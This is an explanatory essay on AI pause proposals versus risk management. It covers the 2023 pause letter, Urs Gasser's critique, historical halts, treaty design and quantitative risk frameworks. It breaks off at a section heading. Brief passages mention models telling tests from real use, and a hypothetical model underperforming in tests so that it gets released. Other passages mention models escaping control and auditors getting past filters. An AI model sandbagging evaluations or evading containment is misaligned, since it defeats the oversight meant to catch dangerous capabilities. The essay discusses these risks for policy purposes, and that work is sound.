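# Risk management instead of a pause in AI development: what the proposals require and how they differ from moratoria

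## What a pause and risk management each mean

A pause in artificial intelligence development is a temporary halt to some of the work, usually the training of the most capable models. Risk management is the repeated work of finding the ways a system could do harm, estimating and judging those risks, reducing the ones that are too large and watching for new ones, with named people responsible for it. The two became competing proposals in spring 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. In *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), an interview published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Urs Gasser, who holds a chair of public policy there, called instead for "comprehensive risk management" over a system's whole life. A risk-management rule can also order a halt, and several existing ones do.

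### How a frontier model comes to be

The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A single frontier model can write text and code, answer questions about science and operate a computer. Developers do not program these abilities line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a model into six stages.

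Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, when the model gets something wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The resulting base model has broad general knowledge but is unrefined. In post-training, developers show it chosen examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, testing it along the way until they are satisfied with the results. Then they build a system around the model, with a chat window, filters and tools such as web search. They deploy the system inside or outside the company,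 then monitor and update it.

A rule can act at any of these points. Pretraining is the easiest for an outsider to see, because it needs so many chips. A government can require notice of any run above a certain number of FLOP, or forbid it. But FLOP are only a proxy for what a model will be able to do, and an increasingly poor one. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used, neither of which a cap on pretraining would limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses a cap on training compute as his working model of a treaty and concedes that it would not really pause development, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

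Tests of the model's abilities fit most naturally in post-training, when developers are already testing it. Internal use comes next and is easy to forget. A company may already be using a model to write code before the public has seen it, and outsiders know especially little about this stage. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover internal use.

A company has the most options for managing risk when it releases a model. It can give a small group of users access first and widen access as it learns (a staged release), or keep the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. If it publishes the weights for download, it loses most of those options, because nobody can recall the weights.

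### The vocabulary, with a car

Gasser compared independent audits of AI with automobile inspections, and cars can illustrate most of the terms used in risk management. A brake failure is a hazard, an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the same weak brakes are a greater risk on a school bus in the mountains than on a tractor in a flat field. Measuring the braking force on a test bench is an evaluation. An evaluation of an AI model tests what it can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a security hole. Seat belts are safeguards, and so is a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

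Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a company or a society has decided in advance to accept. The European Union's law on periodic vehicle tests, *Directive 2014/45/EU* (2014), puts a tolerance into practice by classing defects as minor, major or dangerous. A car can pass with minor defects. If a defect is dangerous, the authorities may suspend the car's use on public roads until it is repaired, according to the summary in EU Monitor's *Directive 2014/45*. An ordinary inspection scheme can therefore halt the use of one car without halting all traffic.

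Inspectors under the same law must be competent and free of conflicts of interest. Independent audits follow the same principle, with a body that the developer does not control checking the developer's claims and practices. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by test results, that a system is safe enough under specific conditions. It has no real counterpart in the yearly inspection, but the maker of a driverless bus might have to write something similar to show that the bus is safe enough on a particular route at a particular speed. The maker would then need a new argument to run the bus on a motorway.

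The comparison with vehicle inspection has limits. Inspectors check for known faults, and a car changes little between the test and the road. Gasser himself pointed out that some AI systems evolve as people use them and that experts cannot assess every effect on society. Bengio and colleagues find that a model's performance before release does not reliably predict risk afterwards, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. There is also no agreed standard for passing. Developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is no established way for anyone to validate that decision before release.

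AI risk management may take decades to mature, Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Nuclear regulators concentrate on the limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core, and drug regulators ask for trials against health measures chosen beforehand. AI risk is broader and vaguer, and the systems that cause most concern do not exist yet, so nobody can study them. Some people conclude that development should wait until risk management is mature, and others conclude that regulation should wait. Karnofsky thinks both waits are too long and prefers rough commitments now, published early and revised often. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that write such commitments.) His point about time is a good one against both camps, but it assumes that people can recover when the early, rough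 versions fail, which supporters of a pause doubt.

### Fixed pauses, conditional pauses, moratoria and bans

A fixed pause halts some AI development for a set time, regardless of what tests of a particular model show. It is simple to explain and hard to game. In Finke's comparison of ways to end a treaty, a fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on what he calls accuracy, which is whether the restriction ends when the danger has been dealt with. Developers who expect the pause to lapse can also use it to prepare for a bigger effort afterwards.

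A conditional pause begins when a stated danger sign appears and ends when stated safeguards are in place. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy included one. If a model reached the level OpenAI called "Critical", further development was to halt until safeguards and security controls met a matching standard. Meta's policy of the same period ruled out release at "High" and further development at "Critical".

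Supporters of a conditional pause say that halting later gives safety researchers stronger models to study, and that more people will agree to stop a model that looks dangerous than to stop everything today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, argues that the halt has to come before anyone trains a system with dangerous abilities, because researchers can't reliably predict when those abilities will emerge. Much of this disagreement depends on when a model becomes dangerous. A test after training is early enough if the harm comes through release, but it may be too late if a model can do serious damage from inside the company, by escaping control or by speeding up the design of its successors.

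A moratorium is a halt that all relevant developers agree to or must obey, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Because it applies to more than one company, it raises questions about treaties and rivals that a single company's pause does not. A permanent ban has no end condition, but if it is set by treaty, the parties can always end it if they all consent. It is harder for one party to withdraw alone. Finke quotes the general rule that a member normally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on termination or withdrawal.

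### Six questions for any proposal

The labels hide a good deal. A "pause" may cover one model or a whole industry, and "risk management" may mean a binding order or a document on a website. These questions get at the substance:

1. What triggers the restriction?
2. What does it cover?
3. How long does it last?
4. Who must prove what?
5. Who decides?
6. How does anyone check compliance?

The trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute or a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Numbers fixed in advance quickly become outdated. *AI breakout time*, an essay on enforceable pauses, proposes a movable threshold, set low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from permitted models would still need some minimum time to build gravely dangerous ones. This makes sense in principle, but someone would have to estimate that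 time, which looks about as hard as predicting dangerous abilities.

Restricting only one ingredient of AI development, such as chips, makes adequate coverage difficult. The draft treaty estimates that inspectors would have to cut the minimum size of the chip clusters they monitor by a factor of three every year to keep the same control over models' eventual capabilities. A hypothetical threshold of 9,000 chips would fall to 1,000 after two years. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

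Existing treaties offer little guidance on how long a pause should last. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He rates tying the end to progress in safety high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability, and experts disagree on what progress would be enough. He recommends combining a fixed term with such conditions. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing them. If governments could not agree on the draft, the agreement would either be extended by two years or end. Any signatory could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

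When evidence is thin, as it usually is in AI, the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work) until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll had a similar result. Under that standard, a lack of evidence blocks development, whereas under an ordinary capability threshold work continues until a test shows danger, so a weak test helps the developer. Several companies took a middle position in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

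The decision may fall to the developer's chief executive, a regulator, a panel of experts or a group of governments. If experts decide, governments may refuse to sign because they rank the dangers differently or would accept more risk. Finke therefore lets his new organisation propose the conditions but leaves it to the signatories to accept them.

Compliance is the hardest of the six for any international halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sketches a "pause button", a combination of technical controls, tracing and legal authority that would block training runs above agreed thresholds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposed pause between the United States and China in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Even if both countries comply perfectly, their stocks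 of computing power keep growing while the models stand still. A country that cheats in the fourth year can therefore catch up with the frozen frontier faster than one that cheats in the first, and checks that were good enough at the start may be too slow by the end.

### One model under two rules

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron, with a pretraining run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It already sells an older model, Egret, which took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

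A fixed pause might be a law that forbids every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP from 1 March to 31 August. Under such a law, Heron's half-finished run stops on 1 March. Nobody has tested Heron, and the law doesn't require a test, because an inspector only has to confirm that the run has stopped. The run resumes on 1 September, whether or not anyone has learnt how to make Heron safer. Egret is below the limit, so the company may keep post-training and selling it during the pause, even if the post-training gives Egret the ability that worried the legislators.

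In a hypothetical case with a risk-management rule instead of the pause, Heron's run continues, with tests at set points. The April tests find nothing alarming. In June, after post-training, Heron guides people with no training in biology through laboratory steps that they could not manage with a search engine. That crosses a capability threshold, so the rule forbids release, limits internal use to a small team and requires a safety case. The company adds filters, but outside auditors get round them in four days. The company rebuilds the filters, and in August the auditors fail to get past them. The regulator then allows release to a few hundred vetted customers. Egret has to pass the same tests. These restrictions depend on the June results. If Heron had performed worse in the tests than it does in ordinary use, it would have gone on sale in July.

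The rule could also combine the two approaches by requiring training to stop if Heron can do most of the work of the company's own AI researchers unaided, and to stay stopped until the auditors accept the safeguards against losing control of it. If the June tests show that ability, Heron enters a conditional pause, which may last much longer than six months. A legislature can also combine the approaches by imposing a fixed pause and using the time to hire auditors and write thresholds. But under the conditional pause, Heron's competitors can keep training their models unless the same rule covers them and the same tests find that ability in their models.

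## The 2023 pause letter and Urs Gasser's reply

The fixed pause in the Heron example has a start date, an end date and a limit in FLOP. The letter that began the public argument, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), has only a rough version of each. It is about two pages long, and much of the later disagreement comes from what it leaves unspecified.

### What the letter asked for

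OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month, and the signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The halt had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the halt, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit and oversee. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

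Under the letter's proposal, companies could keep selling GPT-4 and all other AI systems already on the market. The signatories wanted more research on making existing systems accurate, transparent and robust. They also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

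"More powerful than GPT-4" is hard to turn into a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted. The institute replied the same day, 31 March, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that training compute is a good proxy for power, so the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It didn't specify the threshold, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. The institute's policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), reprinted an outside estimate that GPT-4 used about eight times as much training compute as the next largest model. A limit at GPT-4's level would therefore immediately have stopped OpenAI from using more compute, while letting its rivals increase theirs about eightfold. The institute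 thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may be right, but OpenAI's lead would still have shrunk, so the company had the most to lose by agreeing.

The end of the pause is just as unclear. The letter called for "at least" six months, with no maximum and no rule for resuming. In the policy paper, published three weeks later, the institute described its request as a pause until the labs have protocols that make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. On that reading, the six-month halt becomes a moratorium that ends only when this condition is met, and it could last many years.

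The condition is incomplete. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how sure a judge has to be, but it doesn't specify how much danger may remain in a system that counts as safe, which is the question of risk tolerance. A footnote to the letter cites as legal precedent an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much milder requirement, which cars meet even though their brakes sometimes fail.

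The institute conceded in the FAQ that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but said the pause would help to channel political will. The policy paper argued that a pause would give policymakers a fixed target while they laid the foundations. The institute also believed that the leading companies would privately welcome a halt but felt unable to stop alone, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. For support, the letter quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

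### Gasser's objections against the text

TUM published its interview with Gasser on 3 April. He agreed with the signatories that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems that would always be reliable, helpful, honest and harmless, but he denied that a pause would bring anyone closer to knowing.

One of Gasser's reasons was that nobody could enforce a moratorium worldwide. But the institute wanted to bind only what it called a very small pool of actors. Training at GPT-4's scale took thousands of specialised chips over several months, so a handful of companies could have brought about the halt by agreeing to it. However, the letter names no inspector or penalty, and it proposes no mechanism for its fallback, a government moratorium. The policy paper also contains some evidence for Gasser's view. Companies in countries under American export controls had got round those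 controls by renting chips from cloud providers.

Gasser's remedy is no more global than the pause, but partial coverage weakens it less. An audit that catches a faulty medical chatbot in Munich is useful even if nobody audits chatbots in Shanghai, whereas a pause intended to stop a race achieves little if one serious competitor continues development.

Gasser also thought it impossible to put the regulations in place within six months. The institute had said much the same three days earlier. His objection is a reason not to expect finished rules by the end of the pause, but it doesn't settle whether a pause is worthwhile. Slow legislation is also a problem for Gasser's own position. The European Union's AI Act, which he endorsed, was still a draft two years after the European Commission had proposed it, and he described the US Congress as gridlocked. While the law was unfinished, the signatories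 wanted companies to wait, whereas Gasser wanted them to keep improving the technology and the safeguards together.

His complaint about attention is partly fair. He said the letter invoked artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task) and GPT-4's successors, when ChatGPT was already reproducing misinformation and bias on a large scale. The pause would not have changed ChatGPT's answers. The letter does mention propaganda and lost jobs, but it never mentions bias or discrimination. The institute later addressed some of this by calling such harms deeply concerning in the FAQ, and its policy paper gives the example of a credit-scoring system that discriminates against ethnic groups. It is hard to establish whether the letter drew attention away from present harms. Gasser offered no evidence that it did, and public alarm about future systems could just as easily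 have raised interest in regulating current ones.

Finally, Gasser argued that the demands distracted people from existing tools. He listed the OECD's AI principles, with more than 400 implementation tools, a 70-page American guideline on detecting bias, specialised audit firms and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns principles of good conduct and can then monitor another model's output. This is his weakest objection, and he partly conceded it by adding that what mattered most was whether anyone implemented the tools. The institute pointed out that the main American framework for AI risk was voluntary and allowed a company to "accept" the risks it created for society. Gasser's one example of a tool with real force was the interim ban that Italy's data protection authority had just imposed on ChatGPT, which was itself a halt.

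Gasser and the signatories both wanted independent audits and legal rules, so they disagreed largely about the order of steps and who should bear the burden of proof. The signatories wanted developers to stop first, then write the protocols, and build larger systems only once there was good reason for confidence in them. The policy paper extends this approach beyond the pause. Developers would need a comprehensive risk assessment before using large amounts of computing power. Before deployment, they would also need a certificate from an accredited auditor, which they would get only by demonstrating that they had reduced the risks.

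Gasser argued that there is no single point at which anyone can forecast a system's effects, because the history of technology shows how hard it is to predict good and bad uses. If he is right, developers may never be able to give the proof that the signatories wanted, but they also cannot know that their next model is harmless. Whether it is better to pause or continue by default depends on whether society can recover from the mistakes. Learning from use is reasonable for a chatbot that gets facts wrong, but it is a much worse way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

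### What Gasser's alternative would take

Gasser began with red lines, uses that a society does not want even if they are technically possible. His example was autonomous weapons, and he noted that the draft AI Act would ban comprehensive social scoring. A legislature would have to define each forbidden use precisely enough for a court to apply, and someone would have to find the violations. That is feasible when a city scores its residents but harder with a general-purpose model, whose developer may never learn what a customer does with it. A ban on uses also does not cover a model that is dangerous while it is still inside the company.

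Gasser's life-cycle risk management would impose stricter requirements where the possible harm to people and the environment is greater. Someone would therefore have to assign the risk level, which is hard when the same model drafts birthday cards and sorts job applications. Gasser did not say what should happen when a developer cannot reduce a large risk. If the developer must then stop, his scheme contains a conditional pause; otherwise, it requires nothing further in the most dangerous cases.

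Independent audits need access to the model and the company's records, a standard to check against, and some consequence for failure. Gasser strongly supported audits but did not say whether a failed one should block release. Under the institute's policy paper, by contrast, a system without a certificate could not go on the market.

Because experts cannot foresee every social effect, Gasser also wanted ways for disadvantaged and underrepresented groups to take part in the discussion. The researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models that the letter cites, had made a similar demand in a reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023). Their examples included artists whose work companies take, gig workers, immigrants who face automated border controls, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. A regulator could give such groups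 paid seats on a panel or a right to be heard before it approves a system. Gasser admitted that including these groups would not be easy and proposed no procedure.

The same researchers wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, which would make audits easier, and to take responsibility for what their products generate. They agreed with the signatories about watermarks. But they objected to treating AI development as a fixed path where people can choose only its speed, a criticism that also applies to some supporters of risk management.

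Finally, Gasser wanted binding law. Without it, the other measures on his list would only be advice. He suggested that the prominent signatories press Congress instead of calling for a pause. They could have done both, and the institute published its recommendations to policymakers nine days later.

### Other replies in 2023

Some opponents of the pause held very different views from Gasser's. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, who work at three American think tanks, argued in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* that existing law could probably handle most applications. They cited civil rights law, consumer protection and the power to recall defective products, and wanted new tools to respond to actual problems, not anticipated ones. The duties Gasser wanted would begin during development, before any actual problem had arisen.

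They also wrongly described the letter as a call to freeze AI research and deployment. One of their main examples of what a pause might delay was medical AI at the Cleveland Clinic, including early detection of strokes and cancers, but such software hardly depends on training a model larger than GPT-4. They argued more convincingly that if only democracies halted, the democracies' advantage over China could erode, and they recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead. The institute's answer that nobody can catch up in six months works for a six-month pause but not for one that continues until somebody proves the protocols adequate.

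Nineteen current, past and incoming presidents of AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, signed a milder letter. They asked governments to encourage good practice in risk assessment and to regulate applications, and asked companies to give university researchers access to their models. They did not mention a pause. Bart Selman of Cornell University signed both this letter and the pause letter.

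### The recombinant DNA halt

The signatories argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before. A footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics, and the FAQ adds the halt to recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. The DNA case is the most instructive because scientists stopped voluntarily and later resumed under rules.

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. As Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the biologist Robert Pollack warned that a cancer-causing gene might spread among people, and Mertz gave up the experiment. Other researchers continued the work, and by the summer of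 1973 they had got bacteria to copy and use foreign genes.

In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking for a voluntary moratorium until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and decided that most of the work should go ahead under strict safeguards.

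Berg and four co-authors proposed in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Experiments with minimal risk needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating and drinking. High-risk work needed airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and organisms that could grow only in the laboratory. Scientists were to put off a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, because no available containment was good enough. The standards would start strict and change as people learned more.

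Both sides of the AI dispute can cite this history. The outcome resembles Gasser's proposal, with requirements that rise with risk and regular reassessment, plus a continuing halt to the riskiest work. But the scientists stopped first, and the moratorium gave them time to hold the conference. The timing also supports both sides. Provisional rules took seven months, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not issue official guidelines until July 1976, two years after the letter.

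The NIH guidelines were more precise than AI rules are. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the highest, feeding tests in animals had to confirm that the bacteria were safe. No federal, state or local bill to control the research became law, but the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. No public agency has that power over companies that pay for their own training runs.

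Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well for later controversies such as stem cells and genetically modified crops, which involved economic self-interest and deeper ethical conflict. The people who called for a halt in 1974 would have to stop their own experiments, and they acted before an entrenched opposition had formed. Prominent signatories of the 2023 letter include the chief executive of Stability AI and three researchers at DeepMind, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

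Commercial interests were also present in the 1970s. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that a team at the University of California, San Francisco later broke the rules in the race to clone insulin. If commercial incentives could weaken compliance among university biologists, voluntary commitments by AI companies, whether to pause or to manage risk, deserve some suspicion. Yi also reports the criticism that the conference considered only technical risks and excluded people the technology might affect. Gasser wanted to fill the same gap for AI.

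Another problem is how to study a danger without creating it. *Trust in Science*, an article on the ban on editing the human germline, quotes Philippe Kourilsky, a participant at Asilomar, who asked how anyone could determine the reality without experimenting and taking at least a minimum of risk. The conference's answer was containment. An AI developer would need an equivalent setting, where researchers can study a dangerous model without it doing harm, and a test of that setting as concrete as counting surviving bacteria.

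The feared hazards did not appear. Berg wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years without any documented harm to public health. Opponents of an AI pause can reasonably cite this as a false alarm. However, the moratorium slowed research only briefly, and nobody in 1974 had the data to know the alarm was false.

### The pause on gain-of-function funding

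Gain-of-function research here means altering a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn what might arise in nature. In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause had no fixed end date and was to last while the government reviewed the risks and benefits. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing individual proposals before funding them.

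The federal funding pause is a closer match than Asilomar for the government moratorium in the letter, because officials imposed it. It also ended in risk management, with extra scrutiny for the most dangerous experiments. It lasted more than three years for one narrow field, which is reason to doubt that a pause in AI development would be finished in six months. Because it applied only to federal money, a privately funded laboratory could legally have continued.

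### After the letter

The labs did not pause. On 30 May 2023 the institute wrote in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had intensified. On the same day, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who publicly endorsed the letter's gravest concern while their labs kept training models.

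By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute listed as gains that the EU had strengthened its draft law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said that no new laws had passed. The institute now recommended registration of large computing resources, audits, and deployment licences that developers would get only by proving their systems safe. This is risk management with the burden of proof on the developer, and it is much closer to Gasser's position than the letter's headline call for a pause. But the binding rules Gasser preferred to a pause were not in force either, and companies had continued to develop AI during the six months.

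Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, returned to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He now wants companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, but he still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 and asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks studying current models can give almost endless insight into what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two spent on this could greatly reduce the danger.

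Amodei has an interest in the answer, since the 2023 halt would have applied to his own company. He still makes a serious argument for pausing late, when researchers may learn more in the same number of months. But his argument deals mainly with technical research, and the institute had also wanted time for governments to catch up. Legislators can set up an agency or train auditors without having a deceptive model to examine. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down in 2026, and that benefit was available in 2023 too. It is unclear whether governments would have used the time, since they had the same six months without a pause and, by Marcus's account, produced mostly talk.

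## A full risk-management procedure for AI, on the model of other industries

Gasser listed what comprehensive risk management should contain but didn't describe how a company would carry it out from start to finish. Older industries follow a fairly standard sequence. An organisation decides how much risk it will accept, looks for hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the estimated risk is above the accepted level, the organisation reduces it and estimates again. It keeps checking the risk afterwards and makes named people responsible for each part of the work.

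ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is a 16-page guideline from the International Organization for Standardization that any organisation can apply to any kind of risk. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, so a company could follow the guideline while managing mainly the risks to its profits. Nobody can certify a company against ISO 31000, so a claim to follow it is hard to check. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues keep ISO's sequence of steps but prefer the definition of risk in safety standards, which is the probability and severity of harm to people.

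The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote a voluntary risk-management framework for AI, which the Future of Life Institute criticised in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups the work into four functions: Govern (assigning responsibility), Map (finding the risks of a system in its setting), Measure (estimating those risks) and Manage (reducing them). NIST spent 18 months on the framework with more than 240 organisations and is now revising it.

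Neither document specifies how much risk is too much. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) comes closer to a usable rule, because it specifies when a developer has to stop. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues wrote it at SaferAI, a research organisation, for developers of frontier models.

### Risk tolerance in numbers

Campos and colleagues want a developer to state its risk tolerance as probability times severity over a period, for example a maximum chance per year of causing a given amount of economic damage. If nobody can quantify the severity, the developer should describe a scenario and limit its probability. Their example is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

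They offer the 10% only as an illustration, but regulators in older industries accept far lower risks. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of non-stop flight). Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must show that the chance of core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. Ziosi and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it achieves.

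AI has no equivalent figures. NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, and developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. But these thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is only one part of the risk. The same hacking ability is more dangerous if thousands of criminals can use it than if 50 vetted customers can, and it is more dangerous still if hospitals run old software.

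Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds compared with a baseline such as a search engine, the company's previous model or a competitor's latest one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide growth in total risk. If every company compares its new model with the newest rival, each release may seem to add little risk, even though the models on sale are together much more dangerous than they were two years earlier. Measuring total risk against a fixed tolerance would reveal the increase.

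### From a hazard to an estimate

Once a developer has set its risk tolerance, it needs a list of what could go wrong. Campos and colleagues would start from published catalogues of AI risks and let a developer drop a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Experts inside and outside the company would then probe the model without a fixed list (open-ended red teaming). For instance, a developer may have assumed that a model can help with biological weapons only through what it learnt in training. If the model can read very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge, and the developer has to revise its account of the risk.

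The developer next describes, step by step, how each hazard could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers work backwards from an accident to the faults that could cause it (a fault tree) and forwards from a first fault to its possible results (an event tree). Ziosi and colleagues sketch a similar chain for AI, in which a criminal group with moderate resources uses AI to collect email addresses, write ransomware and compose convincing messages for an attack on small businesses.

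Breaking an attack into steps shows how modest help at each step can have a large combined effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group succeeds at each of three steps half the time, so one attempt in eight works. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 80%, about half of all attempts work, four times as many as before. A developer that tested the model on only one step would see a much smaller effect.

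Campos and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities through structured surveys of experts, tied to tests. For example, the experts might say which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then form a test, so a model's result would correspond to an estimated change in real-world risk. This is most practical for cyberattacks, where Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have already applied a quantitative method to nine risk models. They think it is much harder for discrimination, which is hard to quantify, and for loss of control, which has no relevant historical data.

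The developer also has to combine its estimates of different risks. Some industries let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another, but it would be odd to approve a model that helps people build weapons on the grounds that it also prevents a lot of fraud. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly judge each risk separately and don't specify how to combine these judgements.

### When the procedure requires a halt

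SaferAI's framework then links the danger to the safeguards. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for the strength of a safeguard, such as how often attackers get past the filters. The developer decides in advance what level the control indicator must reach if the risk indicator reaches a given level. The risk tolerance determines these pairings, so a developer that chooses a stricter tolerance needs either a less capable model or stronger safeguards.

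In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, must protect the model against theft to level 3 on a published security scale. This is supposed to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% per year. Campos and colleagues admit that nobody can yet rigorously establish such a link between test scores, safeguards and risk. This is a large gap, because the whole framework depends on these links.

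The proposed procedure includes control indicators for three kinds of safeguard. Containment keeps people from stealing the model and keeps the model from escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters and checks on customers, limit what users can do with it. Assurance processes would provide positive evidence that a model able to cause great harm won't do so. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated one that gave a high level of safety for large language models.

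If the developer can't reach the required level of control, it must put development on hold until it can. A measured shortfall triggers this conditional pause, which covers development as well as release and has no maximum length. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice developers can control those risks mainly by limiting what their models can do. A company that kept to a strict risk tolerance might therefore spend a lot of time on hold.

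NIST's framework also calls for a halt when a system's risk is unacceptable, for instance because it could cause a catastrophe. Its development and use "should cease in a safe manner" until people can control the risk. NAIAC (2023), the committee that advises the US president on AI, quoted this passage and concluded that the federal government would have to define its own risk tolerance if it wanted to use the framework. A company would have to do the same, and as long as it sets its own tolerance, it also decides whether the passage ever applies.

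To keep halts short, Campos and colleagues propose that developers do most of the risk-management work before the final training run. A developer can set its risk tolerance, write the scenarios and build the safeguards months ahead, using past trends to forecast which levels the new model will reach. It is also under less commercial pressure to lower its standards when no release date is near. The forecasts may be wrong, so the developer still has to test during training.

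### Monitoring and responsibility

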